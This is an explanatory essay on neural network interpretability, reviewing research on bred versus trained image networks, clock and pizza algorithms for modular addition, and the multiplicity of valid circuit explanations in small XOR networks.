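Kumar and colleagues used weight sweeps to see how the image depends on the parts of each network. They varied one weight at a time while holding the others fixed, and redrew the image at each step. In the bred skull, one weight controls how far the mouth opens. Another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry but leaves the rest of the face intact. They found that changing any weight in the trained network distorted the skull in ways that had no recognisable meaning.

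They repeated the experiment with a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder. The network bred to draw the apple has a weight that swings the stem around the top of the fruit and does nothing else. In the network trained to copy the image, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem, and the stem's colour changes with the background. The network trained to copy the butterfly draws the left and right wings separately.

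Kumar and colleagues call the bred networks' representations unified and factored. "Unified" means that when a feature occurs in several places, such as the two wings, one piece of the network produces all of them. "Factored" means that features which can vary independently, such as the apple and its stem, have separate pieces. They say the trained networks have fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network does the same job separately in several places, and entangled if one piece affects unrelated things. One fault can occur without the other. For example, a network with two clean, independent mechanisms for the left and right eyes would be fractured but not entangled.

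The bred network can be described briefly: it draws an outline, eyes, a nose and a mouth on both sides at once. This account roughly follows the network's own steps. It describes the trained network's picture equally well, so it has some behavioural faithfulness to both networks, but explanatory faithfulness only to the bred one. Kumar and colleagues found no comparably short account of the trained network, though they searched mostly by looking at its patterns.

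The researchers write that they tried to choose sweeps that showed each network at its best while remaining typical. They published all the others, so readers can check whether the selection favoured the researchers' case. The choice of images is harder to check, because Picbreeder's users found thousands of interesting pictures and the paper analyses three. A 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune found that factored representations were common in Picbreeder networks, but Stanley and Clune also worked on the skull experiment.

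Another group (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) has since turned the sweeps into a score in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They add a small amount to each non-zero weight in turn and use a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) to check whether the picture still shows, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass this check. Networks that they trained by gradient descent and pruned with three standard methods scored 0.00 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. This supports the claim that ordinary training gives fragile results, without relying on the original group's visual judgment. But the score measures robustness better than factoring, because a weight that hardly affects the picture passes whether or not it controls anything a person could name.

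### Whether the structure is there in another basis

A more serious objection is that the trained network may be as orderly as the bred one, but in a way that single neurons don't show. Suppose that in one network, neuron A draws the mouth and neuron B draws the eyes. In a second network, one neuron carries A + B and another carries A − B. Each of these two neurons mixes mouth and eyes, but the next layer can recover the mouth by adding their values and halving the result. The two networks' layers hold the same information in different bases, or sets of coordinates, but someone who looks at single neurons will call the second layer entangled.

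Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. First they applied principal component analysis, which rotates a layer's coordinates so that the first new direction captures as much of the variation as possible and each later one captures as much as possible of what is left. The trained network's patterns looked slightly more organised in these coordinates, but still far less organised than the bred network's. Because other rotations might have done better and nobody can try them all, they also ran sweeps that do not favour any basis. They picked a layer at random, then a column of its weights, and moved the whole column in a random direction. The bred network's picture still changed in meaningful ways and stayed symmetric, while the trained network's picture became distorted, as before.

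This reply is strong for symmetry, because if the mouth pattern and the eye pattern are both symmetric, so is every mixture of them. A rotation therefore cannot turn a layer of symmetric patterns into patchwork, or the reverse. The trained layers do contain asymmetric material, but they may also contain an orderly skull hidden beneath it. Kumar and colleagues found a hint of this when they replaced the original networks' unusual mix of activation functions with only ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero, and trained new networks. Skull shapes were visible in these networks' neurons, overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancelled out by the end.

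The reply is weaker for factoring, because a random direction will mix the mouth with the eyes even in a perfectly factored network. These sweeps therefore cannot show whether the trained network has a separate mouth direction. The checks also cover only rotations, so they could miss an orderly structure that a network encodes in a more complicated way.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues that two internal representations can match in everything an observer sees and still respond differently when someone intervenes on them. Thomas compares this to gauge freedom in physics, where different descriptions fit the same measurements. If one part of a model encodes its input differently and a later part compensates, the predictions stay the same, so training on predictions alone doesn't favor either version. But editing one internal variable can have a contained effect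 in one version and scattered effects in the other. Thomas reports no experiments, but the two skulls fit the description well, since they match pixel for pixel until someone changes a weight.

Two models with the same structure can still respond differently to what looks like the same intervention. Doubling the running total on the example string has different effects in the plain and disguised parity counters from the first section. The plain counter goes from 5 to 10 and outputs "even", while the disguised one goes from 22 to 44 and outputs "odd". These are different edits, because doubling the count in the disguised version means changing 22 to 37. Thomas therefore wants edits whose meaning does not depend on the coordinates. No weight in the trained skull network has an obvious counterpart in the bred one, so comparing single sweeps proves little. The overall pattern is better evidence.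 Most changes to one network leave a recognisable skull, while almost any change to the other ruins it.

### Human choice, wiring and the missing target

People also helped shape the bred network. Users tend to like symmetric images, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between steps 20 and 36, long before any of them looked like a skull. Later images inherited it. The main result still holds, because it needs only two networks that draw the same picture in different ways. But the cause of the difference is uncertain, because the two processes differed in at least three respects: in breeding, people chose the images, the wiring grew gradually, and nobody was aiming at a skull.

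Kumar and colleagues suspect that the last of these matters most. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley gave NEAT finished Picbreeder images as targets, with no users to choose among images. The resulting networks used many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that evolution also produces sprawling networks when it aims at a fixed picture. However, the experiment removed human choice and added a target at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects.

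Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the site with a vision-language model making the choices (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*). The model gets 20 generations per session and is told to evolve images that resemble familiar objects. The researchers study whether its pictures are as creative as the human ones, but comparing the insides of the networks would help to show how much human taste contributed.

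Wiring clearly has some effect. Do and colleagues kept the connections that determine the bred network's layout, reset the remaining weights to random values and trained them by gradient descent. With the right settings, this produced partly symmetric patterns. They then tried to find suitable wiring without a bred network to copy. Their method compares the neurons in each layer, removes one of any pair with nearly the same pattern, retrains the network and repeats. It reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining patterns were clearer and more symmetric. Other pruning methods did not have this effect when they left the same number of weights. The scores were still modest, ranging from 0.05 for the skull with a weaker optimiser to 0.28 for the butterfly with a better one. The score also depended on depth, peaking at a particular number of layers for each image and falling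 quickly on either side.

Gradient descent can also produce more regular patterns without special wiring. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Lehman and Stanley from the original experiment, trains a second network alongside the one that draws the butterfly. In one version, the second network compresses each neuron's whole picture into two numbers and then rebuilds it. The drawing network's loss includes 0.1 times the rebuilding error. Symmetric and simple patterns are easier to rebuild, so training favours them.

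In the successful runs, the neurons' patterns were visibly more regular than under ordinary training. But the results varied with the seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well, so the outputs matched less closely than in the skull experiment. The version with two numbers also contained many near-copies of the same regular pattern, which made it tidier than patchwork but more repetitive than the bred network, where each feature appears once. Still, networks seem able to develop a more orderly internal structure without human breeders or evolution.

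### From one picture to a language model

Kumar and colleagues use the skull as a metaphor for large models. They worry that a language model could answer a vast range of questions well while being as disordered inside as the network trained to draw the skull, and that this would limit how well it learns and creates new things. Their evidence is thin. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed with an ape's.

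These are differences in behaviour, whereas the skull experiment compares networks that behave alike. Kumar and colleagues also point out that a model may stop making such mistakes while the fracture remains. That is possible, but it means that a model's successes don't count against their view even though its failures count as evidence for it, so only looking inside the model could settle the matter.

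They do cite some work of that kind. Researchers who studied a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello found that it tracked the board with many narrow rules for particular squares. Others found that Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by roughly estimating the sum. The skull was persuasive because a second network did the same job in a visibly better way, and neither of these cases has such a network for comparison. Narrow rules might be the best that a transformer the size of the Othello model can do.

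Other work has found considerable order inside large models. *the world inside neural networks*, from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes language models in which the days of the week and the months lie on loops and the years of history lie on smooth curves. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that when data come from several independent parts, a transformer can represent each part in its own set of directions. For five parts with three states each, a joint representation needs 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, while a factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10. This difference should favor the factored form during training, at least when the parts are independent.

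Sheppard and colleagues accept the loops and curves as signs of good representation, but they cite a 2026 finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not alter its meaning. They suggest that models may have orderly representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues had proposed testing this directly on the small networks by training one network on two skulls, then four, then many more, and checking whether symmetry appears inside. Do and colleagues ran a related test, fitting one network to three different images, and its patterns became less orderly. Three unrelated pictures have less in common than a thousand skulls would, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of more examples of the same thing.

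Even a thorough look inside a large model might not settle the question yet. Sheppard and colleagues concede that researchers cannot currently tell a fractured representation from one that is good but alien to people. Anyone can see what a better network for the skull looks like, because faces are symmetric and the bred network is available for comparison, but nobody has a second network to compare against for most of what a language model does.

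## Modular addition: two algorithms or one

Researchers who have no second network for comparison can compare a network with known mathematics if the task is simple enough. The task they have used most is addition on a clock face. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, which mathematicians write as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). Any whole number n can replace 12, and most experiments use a prime such as 59 or 97.

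With n = 59 there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can test a network on all of them. Two networks that get every pair right give the same answers, although the scores behind those answers may differ. The task became a standard test partly because of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, fails on the other pairs for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets those right as well. Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a small transformer that had grokked the task and found that it used trigonometry to do the addition.

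The network starts with no information about the order of the numbers. It represents each number by its own adjustable list of values, called an embedding. During training, the embeddings tend to form circles. With 97 possible answers, the arrangement that separates them most widely needs 96 dimensions, while a circle needs two. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Beyond Neural Collapse* that training produces the circle because the wider separation lowers the loss by only a small, bounded amount, while the circle reduces the penalty on large weights by an amount that grows with the number of answers.

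### Two ways to add on a circle

Suppose a network places each number *t* at 30 × *t* degrees, so that 8 sits at 240 degrees and 6 at 180. The obvious way to add 8 and 6 is to add their angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm. Nanda and colleagues had described the same method.

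A network works with coordinates, not angles. The coordinates are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6, and two school identities combine them:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 8 and 6 these give 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 60 degrees. The identities multiply one input's coordinates by the other's, which is difficult for an ordinary layer because it only forms weighted sums and passes each one through a fixed function. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, can multiply because it calculates weights from the inputs and then multiplies them by other values that also come from the inputs.

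The pizza algorithm avoids the multiplication by averaging the two points, which gives (−0.75, −0.43). This midpoint is 0.87 from the centre, in the direction of 210 degrees, halfway between 180 and 240. Doubling the direction gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60, so the answer is 2. Sometimes the midpoint lies in the opposite direction from the average of the two angles. For example, the angles of 11 and 1 are 330 and 30 degrees, which average 180, but their midpoint is in the direction of 0 degrees. The answer is still correct because doubling 180 or 0 gives the same direction. The algorithm is called "pizza" because the midpoints of pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices.

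A network can double an angle with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy to build from two ReLU functions, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For the midpoint of 8 and 6, the horizontal coordinate comes out as 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives a vertical coordinate of 0.61. The resulting point lies at 62.6 degrees, slightly off, but still closer to 2 than to any other number. (Yip and colleagues have since given a proof-based account of how a trained network does the doubling.)

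Both algorithms then give every candidate answer *c* a score and output the candidate with the highest one. A network can also use circles on which the numbers go round more than once. On a circle of frequency *f*, the number *t* sits at *f* × 360*t*/*n* degrees, so an ordinary clock has frequency 1. In radians, the scores are:

clock: cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

pizza: |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

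The cosine they share is highest when *c* is the correct sum. The pizza's extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is |cos 30°| = 0.87 for 8 and 6.

### Opposite numbers

The extra factor becomes zero when the inputs lie directly opposite each other on the circle. For example, 8 and 2 sum to 10, while 7 and 1 sum to 8, but the midpoint of both pairs is the centre of the circle, so the pizza algorithm gives every candidate a score of zero.

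With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, so in exact arithmetic the correct answer always has a slight lead. For the most nearly opposite pairs on a single circle, the factor is about 0.03 and the lead over the closest rival is about 0.00015. Errors in the angle doubling easily exceed this lead.

Using several frequencies solves this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. One pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied relied mainly on frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The numbers 40 and 14 are almost opposite on the circle for frequency 17, where the factor is 0.03. The factor is 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two circles, so those two mostly determine the answer. The network's accuracy was 32.8% when the researchers reduced its embeddings to one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

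The network also had a partner for each of these circles, where numbers opposite each other on the original circle end up close together. On a 12-hour clock, the partner circle would place each number at twice its usual angle, so 8 and 2 would both land on 120 degrees. The direction opposite their midpoint is 300 degrees, which is 10 on the ordinary clock, the correct answer to 8 + 2. The partner circles form early in training and contribute little by the end.

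He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested the role of absolute values in simpler networks that add the two embeddings and have no attention. They trained the networks with ReLU, then replaced it with other functions. With the absolute value or the square, the network still got every answer right. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is no better than guessing among the 23 possible answers. This fits the pizza account well, because ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x terms cancel across the neurons.

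They also calculated how much of the weakness remains when a network squares its sums and uses every frequency. For 8 + 6 (mod 23), the scores peak at 14, the correct answer, with two false peaks half as high at 16 (8 + 8) and 12 (6 + 6).

### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained with n = 59. Model B had ordinary attention. In Model A, they fixed all the attention weights at 1, so its attention layer could add embeddings but not multiply them. Both models had circular embeddings, so the researchers could not tell from the embeddings alone which algorithm a model used, and they relied on two measures to find out.

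Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of *a* and *b*. The two effects are identical in the pizza algorithm, which uses the inputs only through their average, but generally differ in the clock algorithm. Gradient symmetricity was 99.4% for Model A and 33.4% for Model B, where 100% means identical effects.

Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among input pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by the spread over all pairs. A low value means that the score depends mostly on how far apart the inputs are, as the pizza formula predicts. The value was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. The pizza formula also explained over 99% of the variation in Model A's scores on each of its main circles, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

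The researchers then trained many transformers with attention part-way between fixed and fully learned. As the learned share rose, the measures moved fairly sharply from pizza-like to clock-like values, and this shift required a larger learned share in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in design can lead networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms for the same task, even when all are perfectly accurate. They also saw signs that the two algorithms were less clearly separated. A very wide network with ordinary attention counted as a pizza by both measures, and a network with ordinary attention showed a pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded.

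The result mattered because of the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar data form similar internal mechanisms. If it is true, what researchers learn from one network will help them understand others. If it fails even for clock arithmetic, a language model might contain many unrelated mechanisms for a single task, and researchers would have to find each one separately. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), on modular multiplication, still cites the clock and the pizza as evidence that one task has several algorithmic solutions, though it also cites the work that unifies them.

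### A shared strategy

That work began with McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), who argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza networks follow the same overall strategy. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one calculation into smaller ones. One example is 45 + 56 (mod 91), where 91 = 7 × 13. Dividing 45 and 56 by 7 leaves remainders of 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Dividing them by 13 leaves 6 and 4, which add up to 10. By the theorem, exactly one number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. That number is 10, which is also the remainder when 45 + 56 = 101 is divided by 91.

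A prime such as 59 has no factors except 1 and itself, so a network cannot do exactly this, but it can do something similar with circles. With n = 66 and frequency 11, numbers that differ by 6 land on the same point. A neuron that responds to that point therefore responds to all 11 numbers with the same remainder after division by 6, which form a coset. With n = 67, which is prime, and the same frequency, numbers that differ by 6 land about 5 degrees apart. A neuron that responds most strongly to 0 will respond almost as strongly to 6 and 61, and a little less to 12 and 55. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the sum over several frequencies picks out the number that scores well on all of them.

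The theory predicts that about ln *n* random frequencies (four for *n* = 59) give a network an even chance of putting the correct answer ahead of every other by a reasonable margin. In transformers of both kinds and in plain networks without attention, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*. When the researchers replaced neurons with fitted sine curves, the networks still got every answer right across a wide range of training settings. For *n* = 66, all the designs favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

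Networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embeddings are an exception that nobody has explained. They use every available frequency, but adding either trained embeddings or another layer cuts the number to a handful.

McCracken and colleagues also found that the odd shapes of some embeddings came from the choice of axes. Only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had circular embeddings by the original test. In others, the embeddings looked like lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues took as signs of further algorithms. McCracken and colleagues found that these plots had paired components from different frequencies. Plotting a number's horizontal position on one circle against its horizontal position on another gives a looping curve even if both circles are perfect.

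The description of the shared strategy is loose, however. The researchers acknowledge that, by their definition, any neuron that follows a sine curve responds to approximate cosets. The real finding is therefore that the neurons follow sine curves and that a few frequencies are enough. This first paper treated clocks and pizzas as two implementations of one strategy, much as two programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures.

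### The same disc in both networks

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, arguing that the two kinds of transformer also implement the addition in the same way. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' original Models A and B and looked at the first layer after attention, where the clock and the pizza should differ. In a clock, attention has already added the angles, so the 3,481 input pairs should lie on a circle, with pairs that have the same sum at the same point. In a pizza, the pairs should fill a disc.

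The researchers grouped the neurons by frequency and applied principal component analysis to each group's inputs. Both models showed the same disc, with two components explaining more than 99% of the variance in each. Neurons in both models responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had treated as typical of the pizza algorithm.

Their theorem explains why a disc should appear. Let A and B be the angles of the two inputs on a neuron's circle. Earlier measurements had shown that the input to a first-layer neuron is close to

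cos(A + p) + cos(B + q)

where *p* and *q* are fixed offsets called phases. The order of the inputs makes no difference to a sum, so one might expect the two phases to be equal. If they are, the expression becomes

(cos A + cos B) cos p − (sin A + sin B) sin p

The brackets contain the coordinates of the two points' sum, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. Every neuron in the group mixes these same two numbers, whatever its phase, so the group can only represent a disc.

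If the two phases are independent, the neurons mix the four numbers cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B. Each input then has its own circle, and a pair of positions on two circles is a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock fits neither case because it needs cos(A + B), which contains products such as cos A cos B, and adding a term in A to a term in B cannot produce those products. The theorem therefore rules out a clock in this layer only if the neurons have the simple form, which must be checked by measurement.

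One design does produce the torus. It has no attention and concatenates the two embeddings instead of adding them. In this network, four components each carried about 25% of the variance. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that such networks behave very differently from ones that add the embeddings, but left them for later study.

The torus avoids the problem with opposite numbers. On an ordinary clock, the four coordinates are (−0.5, −0.87, 0.5, 0.87) for 8 and 2 and (−0.87, −0.5, 0.87, 0.5) for 7 and 1, which are different points. Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth turns the torus into the disc, and both pairs become (0, 0). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take this close relation between the torus and the disc as support for universality. In their view, every design computes the same map from a torus to a circle, and some pass through a flattened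 torus on the way.

They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. If a neuron's phases are equal, that pair should have *a* = *b*. This held for the networks that simply add the embeddings and nearly held for both kinds of transformer, but the pairs from the side-by-side networks were widely scattered. On a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions, the two kinds of transformer were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while each was 0.17 to 0.21 from the side-by-side networks. In deeper transformers of both kinds, the disc often gave way to the clock's circle of sums from the second layer on, which is later than the clock account predicts.

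### What survives of the difference

Much of the reported difference between Models A and B therefore came from the analysis. Zhong and colleagues had classified Model B using its embeddings, gradients and scores, none of which directly shows the intermediate activations. The clock formula described the model's answers correctly but got an intermediate step wrong, so it had behavioural but not explanatory faithfulness.

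Whether equally accurate networks differ inside also depends on the level of description. The two transformers and the side-by-side network all give the same answers, and all find them by combining several frequencies. But in the first layer, both transformers represent the inputs as a disc in two dimensions, while the side-by-side network represents them as a torus in four. Explaining why a network has trouble with opposite numbers requires knowing this geometry, because networks with either shape combine frequencies.

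Some difference between the two kinds of transformer also remains. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that the two kinds are very close on all their measures, but their own figures for gradient symmetricity don't support this. On that measure, the same statistical distance is 0.77 between the two kinds, and 1.24 and 1.35 between each kind and the side-by-side networks. The two kinds clearly differ on average, though individual transformers overlap too much for the measure to classify a single network reliably.

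Part of the reason may be a few neurons that occur only with learned attention. Besides the usual two cosines, their input contains a term that depends on the sum of the angles, which a clock requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe learned attention as a weak non-linearity, too weak to turn the whole layer into a clock.

These few neurons could still matter more than their share of the variance suggests. When Zhong and colleagues cut Model B down to a single circle, its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the inputs, whereas Model A's fell to zero at certain distances. A disc shared by both models does not explain that difference. Removing only the sum-dependent part of Model B's activations would test this directly. If the model then began to fail on opposite numbers, that would suggest it had relied on a small piece of the clock to add them.

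## One small network with many valid explanations

The researchers who argued about clocks and pizzas mostly assumed that each network had one correct description, which better measurements would reveal. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that a computer can check a large share of the candidate explanations. They asked whether explanations are identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data can determine its value. For example, the price of an apple is not identifiable from a receipt that shows only the total for an apple and a pear. An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers use.

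The main example is a network that acts as an exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This is the parity problem for two bits. An engineer can build the gate from simpler ones in several ways. One design checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first is true. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true. Both designs give the same output for each of the four possible input pairs, and the experiment tests whether examining a network's activations is enough to tell which design it uses.

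### Two ways to search

Some researchers first look for a circuit that gives the right answers by itself, then work out what each neuron in it does. Méloux and colleagues call this strategy "where-then-what". They test a circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking the answers. To interpret the circuit, they assign each neuron a logic gate and a cut-off. Activations above the cut-off count as 1, and those below it count as 0. An interpretation is valid if the gates agree with the activations on all inputs.

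Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for its steps in the activations ("what-then-where"). They test a match by copying values from one run into another. Suppose the algorithm is "at least one, but not both", and one neuron seems to compute "both". For the inputs 1 and 1, "both" is true and the answer is 0. Copying in the value of "both" from the run on 0 and 1, which is false, changes the algorithm's answer to 1. The researchers then copy the neuron's activation from the network's run on 0 and 1 into its run on 1 and 1. If the network's answer also changes to 1, the algorithm passes for this swap. A perfect match has to pass for all 16 pairs of runs.

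The XOR network in the main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Both strategies produced many perfect results, and so did the same searches on other small networks:

| | Main XOR network | Average over other small networks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that give every answer correctly | 85 | 52.3 |
| Valid interpretations per circuit | 535.8 | 2,270 |
| Algorithms that match perfectly | 2 (of 2 tested) | 2.7 |
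| Places where an algorithm fits | 159 for the two together | 2.8 per algorithm |

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm in one place. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The researchers also found multiple explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to implement a gate.

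### A pair of rival explanations

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 valid interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. Two of them differ in what the first hidden layer's neurons compute. In one, neuron 1 computes "not both inputs are 1" and neuron 2 computes "neither input is 1", and the other swaps these roles. In both, a neuron in the next layer switches on if "not both" implies "neither", which is true exactly when the inputs are equal. The output neuron reverses this to get XOR.

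The cut-offs show how both can be valid:

| Inputs | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | above 0.321 | above 0.693 |
| one 0 and one 1 | between −0.003 and 0.321 | between 0.230 and 0.693 |
| 1 and 1 | below −0.003 | below 0.230 |

With a cut-off of −0.003, neuron 1 is on unless both inputs are 1, so it computes "not both". With a cut-off of 0.321, it is on only when both inputs are 0, so it computes "neither". Neuron 2 can be read in the same two ways. Each neuron has three levels, one for each possible number of 1s in the input, but the search allows only the values 0 and 1. An interpreter therefore has to ignore one distinction between levels in each neuron, and can choose which. The two explanations no longer conflict if the description allows three values.

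Other disagreements come from gaps in the tests. In some of the 24 interpretations, the output neuron uses only one of the two neurons in the second hidden layer, while in others it uses both. Two such interpretations can agree on all four inputs and differ only when both neurons are off, which never happens in normal operation. An experimenter could force both neurons off to see which interpretation is right, but the tests do not require this.

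The explanations also differ less than the counts suggest. Four of 56 candidate algorithms matched this network perfectly. One was "not both, and at least one", and another was "not (both or neither)", which means the same thing. The remaining two added a redundant check. The circuits overlap too, because a working circuit with one extra, useless connection counts as a new circuit. The result still matters, because these explanations passed the tests researchers use on larger models.

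In larger networks, researchers can't count all the explanations, but they can show that there are many. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. But many circuits can be versions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for the task of copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The circuits varied with how common the words were, and even between repeated searches on words of the same frequency. Yet connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency band also helped with words from the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most bands shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their tests, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different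 rules, and the tests detected the difference.

### The argument for one ideal explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network contains only one ideal explanation, which they call its ur-explanation. They adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's defence of scientific realism, the view that successful theories are roughly true and that the things they describe, such as electrons, exist. Putnam wrote that realism is the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle.

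Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this argument to the network, which would have to be miraculously lucky to predict new cases well if its representations matched nothing in the world. They then apply it to a researcher's explanation of the network. Suppose the explanation correctly predicts the activations in every layer, and interventions on those activations have the expected effects. It would be another miracle if the explanation were nothing like the network's own. They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique.

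The argument is a reason to think that a successful explanation is roughly true, but not that it is the only one. That would also require that two incompatible explanations cannot both succeed, and the XOR networks are evidence against this. Méloux and colleagues point to a similar case in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are based on different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

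A defender of uniqueness could reply that XOR networks are a poor test. With only four basic inputs, they have little opportunity to make the successful new predictions that the argument starts from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to predict the activations themselves, not just which side of a cut-off they fall on. Neither of the rival explanations above predicts three activation levels, but a description based on the number of ones does. Stricter tests would probably eliminate many rivals in this way. But the only explanation certain to pass the strictest test is a trivial one that lists every step of the network's arithmetic.

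Under a looser standard, an explanation's success is weaker evidence that it is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the clock account of modular addition as an example of a faithful explanation, but it predicts a circle where similar transformers turned out to have a disc. The no-miracles argument therefore supports looking for structure inside networks, but it does not establish that only one explanation small enough for people to use will fit.

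Researchers may still have reasons to prefer one valid explanation to another. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that two research groups have given incompatible but apparently valid explanations of the same model. The paper recommends choosing between explanations by several virtues, above all simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary, which means that small changes make the explanation fit worse or become more complicated. These virtues could rule out an explanation with a redundant step, but they do not help with the pair above, because the two explanations use the same gates and differ only in which neuron has which role.

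### Explanations for whom?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on the person who wants it. People bring their own concepts, and their tools have assumptions built in. For example, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder to split a network's activations into separate features has already assumed that features correspond to directions in activation space and that only a few are active at once.

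How precise an explanation must be also depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and credit Nora Belrose with adding that this also requires a metric to define precision. There could still be a single ur-explanation that people's explanations approximate in different ways, but researchers would only ever have the approximations to compare.

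People might also be unable to understand even an ideal explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. The strong version covers everything important for a network's behaviour, and the weak version covers most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on alien concepts, which matter to the computation but which no explanation could convey to a person.

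The conjecture is that a readable and fairly short explanation exists, though it may be hard to find and may use concepts that people do not yet have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not depend on the number of inputs. A lookup table would fail this condition, but it does not generalise, so the conjecture does not cover it.

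Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for the conjecture, and they leave one of its main terms, "explanatory complexity class", for others to define, so nobody can properly test the conjecture yet. If it is true, two generalising models with the same score could still differ in how much work it takes to explain them, but both would have an understandable explanation. That explanation would not have to be unique. A network with several good explanations might even be easier to understand, because a researcher would need to find only one.

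### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva respond to the results of Méloux and colleagues by comparing families of networks instead of single explanations. They define an interpretation as an algorithm at a chosen level of detail, and its implementations as all the networks it correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. To measure how close two interpretations are to equivalence, they take the distance from each implementation of either one to the nearest implementation of the other, and use the largest of these distances.

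Nobody can list every implementation, so the researchers' test, Congruity, samples some. For each of the two models, they create variants by altering parts that do not affect the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer for both models, 0.5 if it is closer three-quarters of the time, and 1 if it is closer half the time. A weakness of this formula is that the score is also 1 if one model's variants are always closer and the other's never are.

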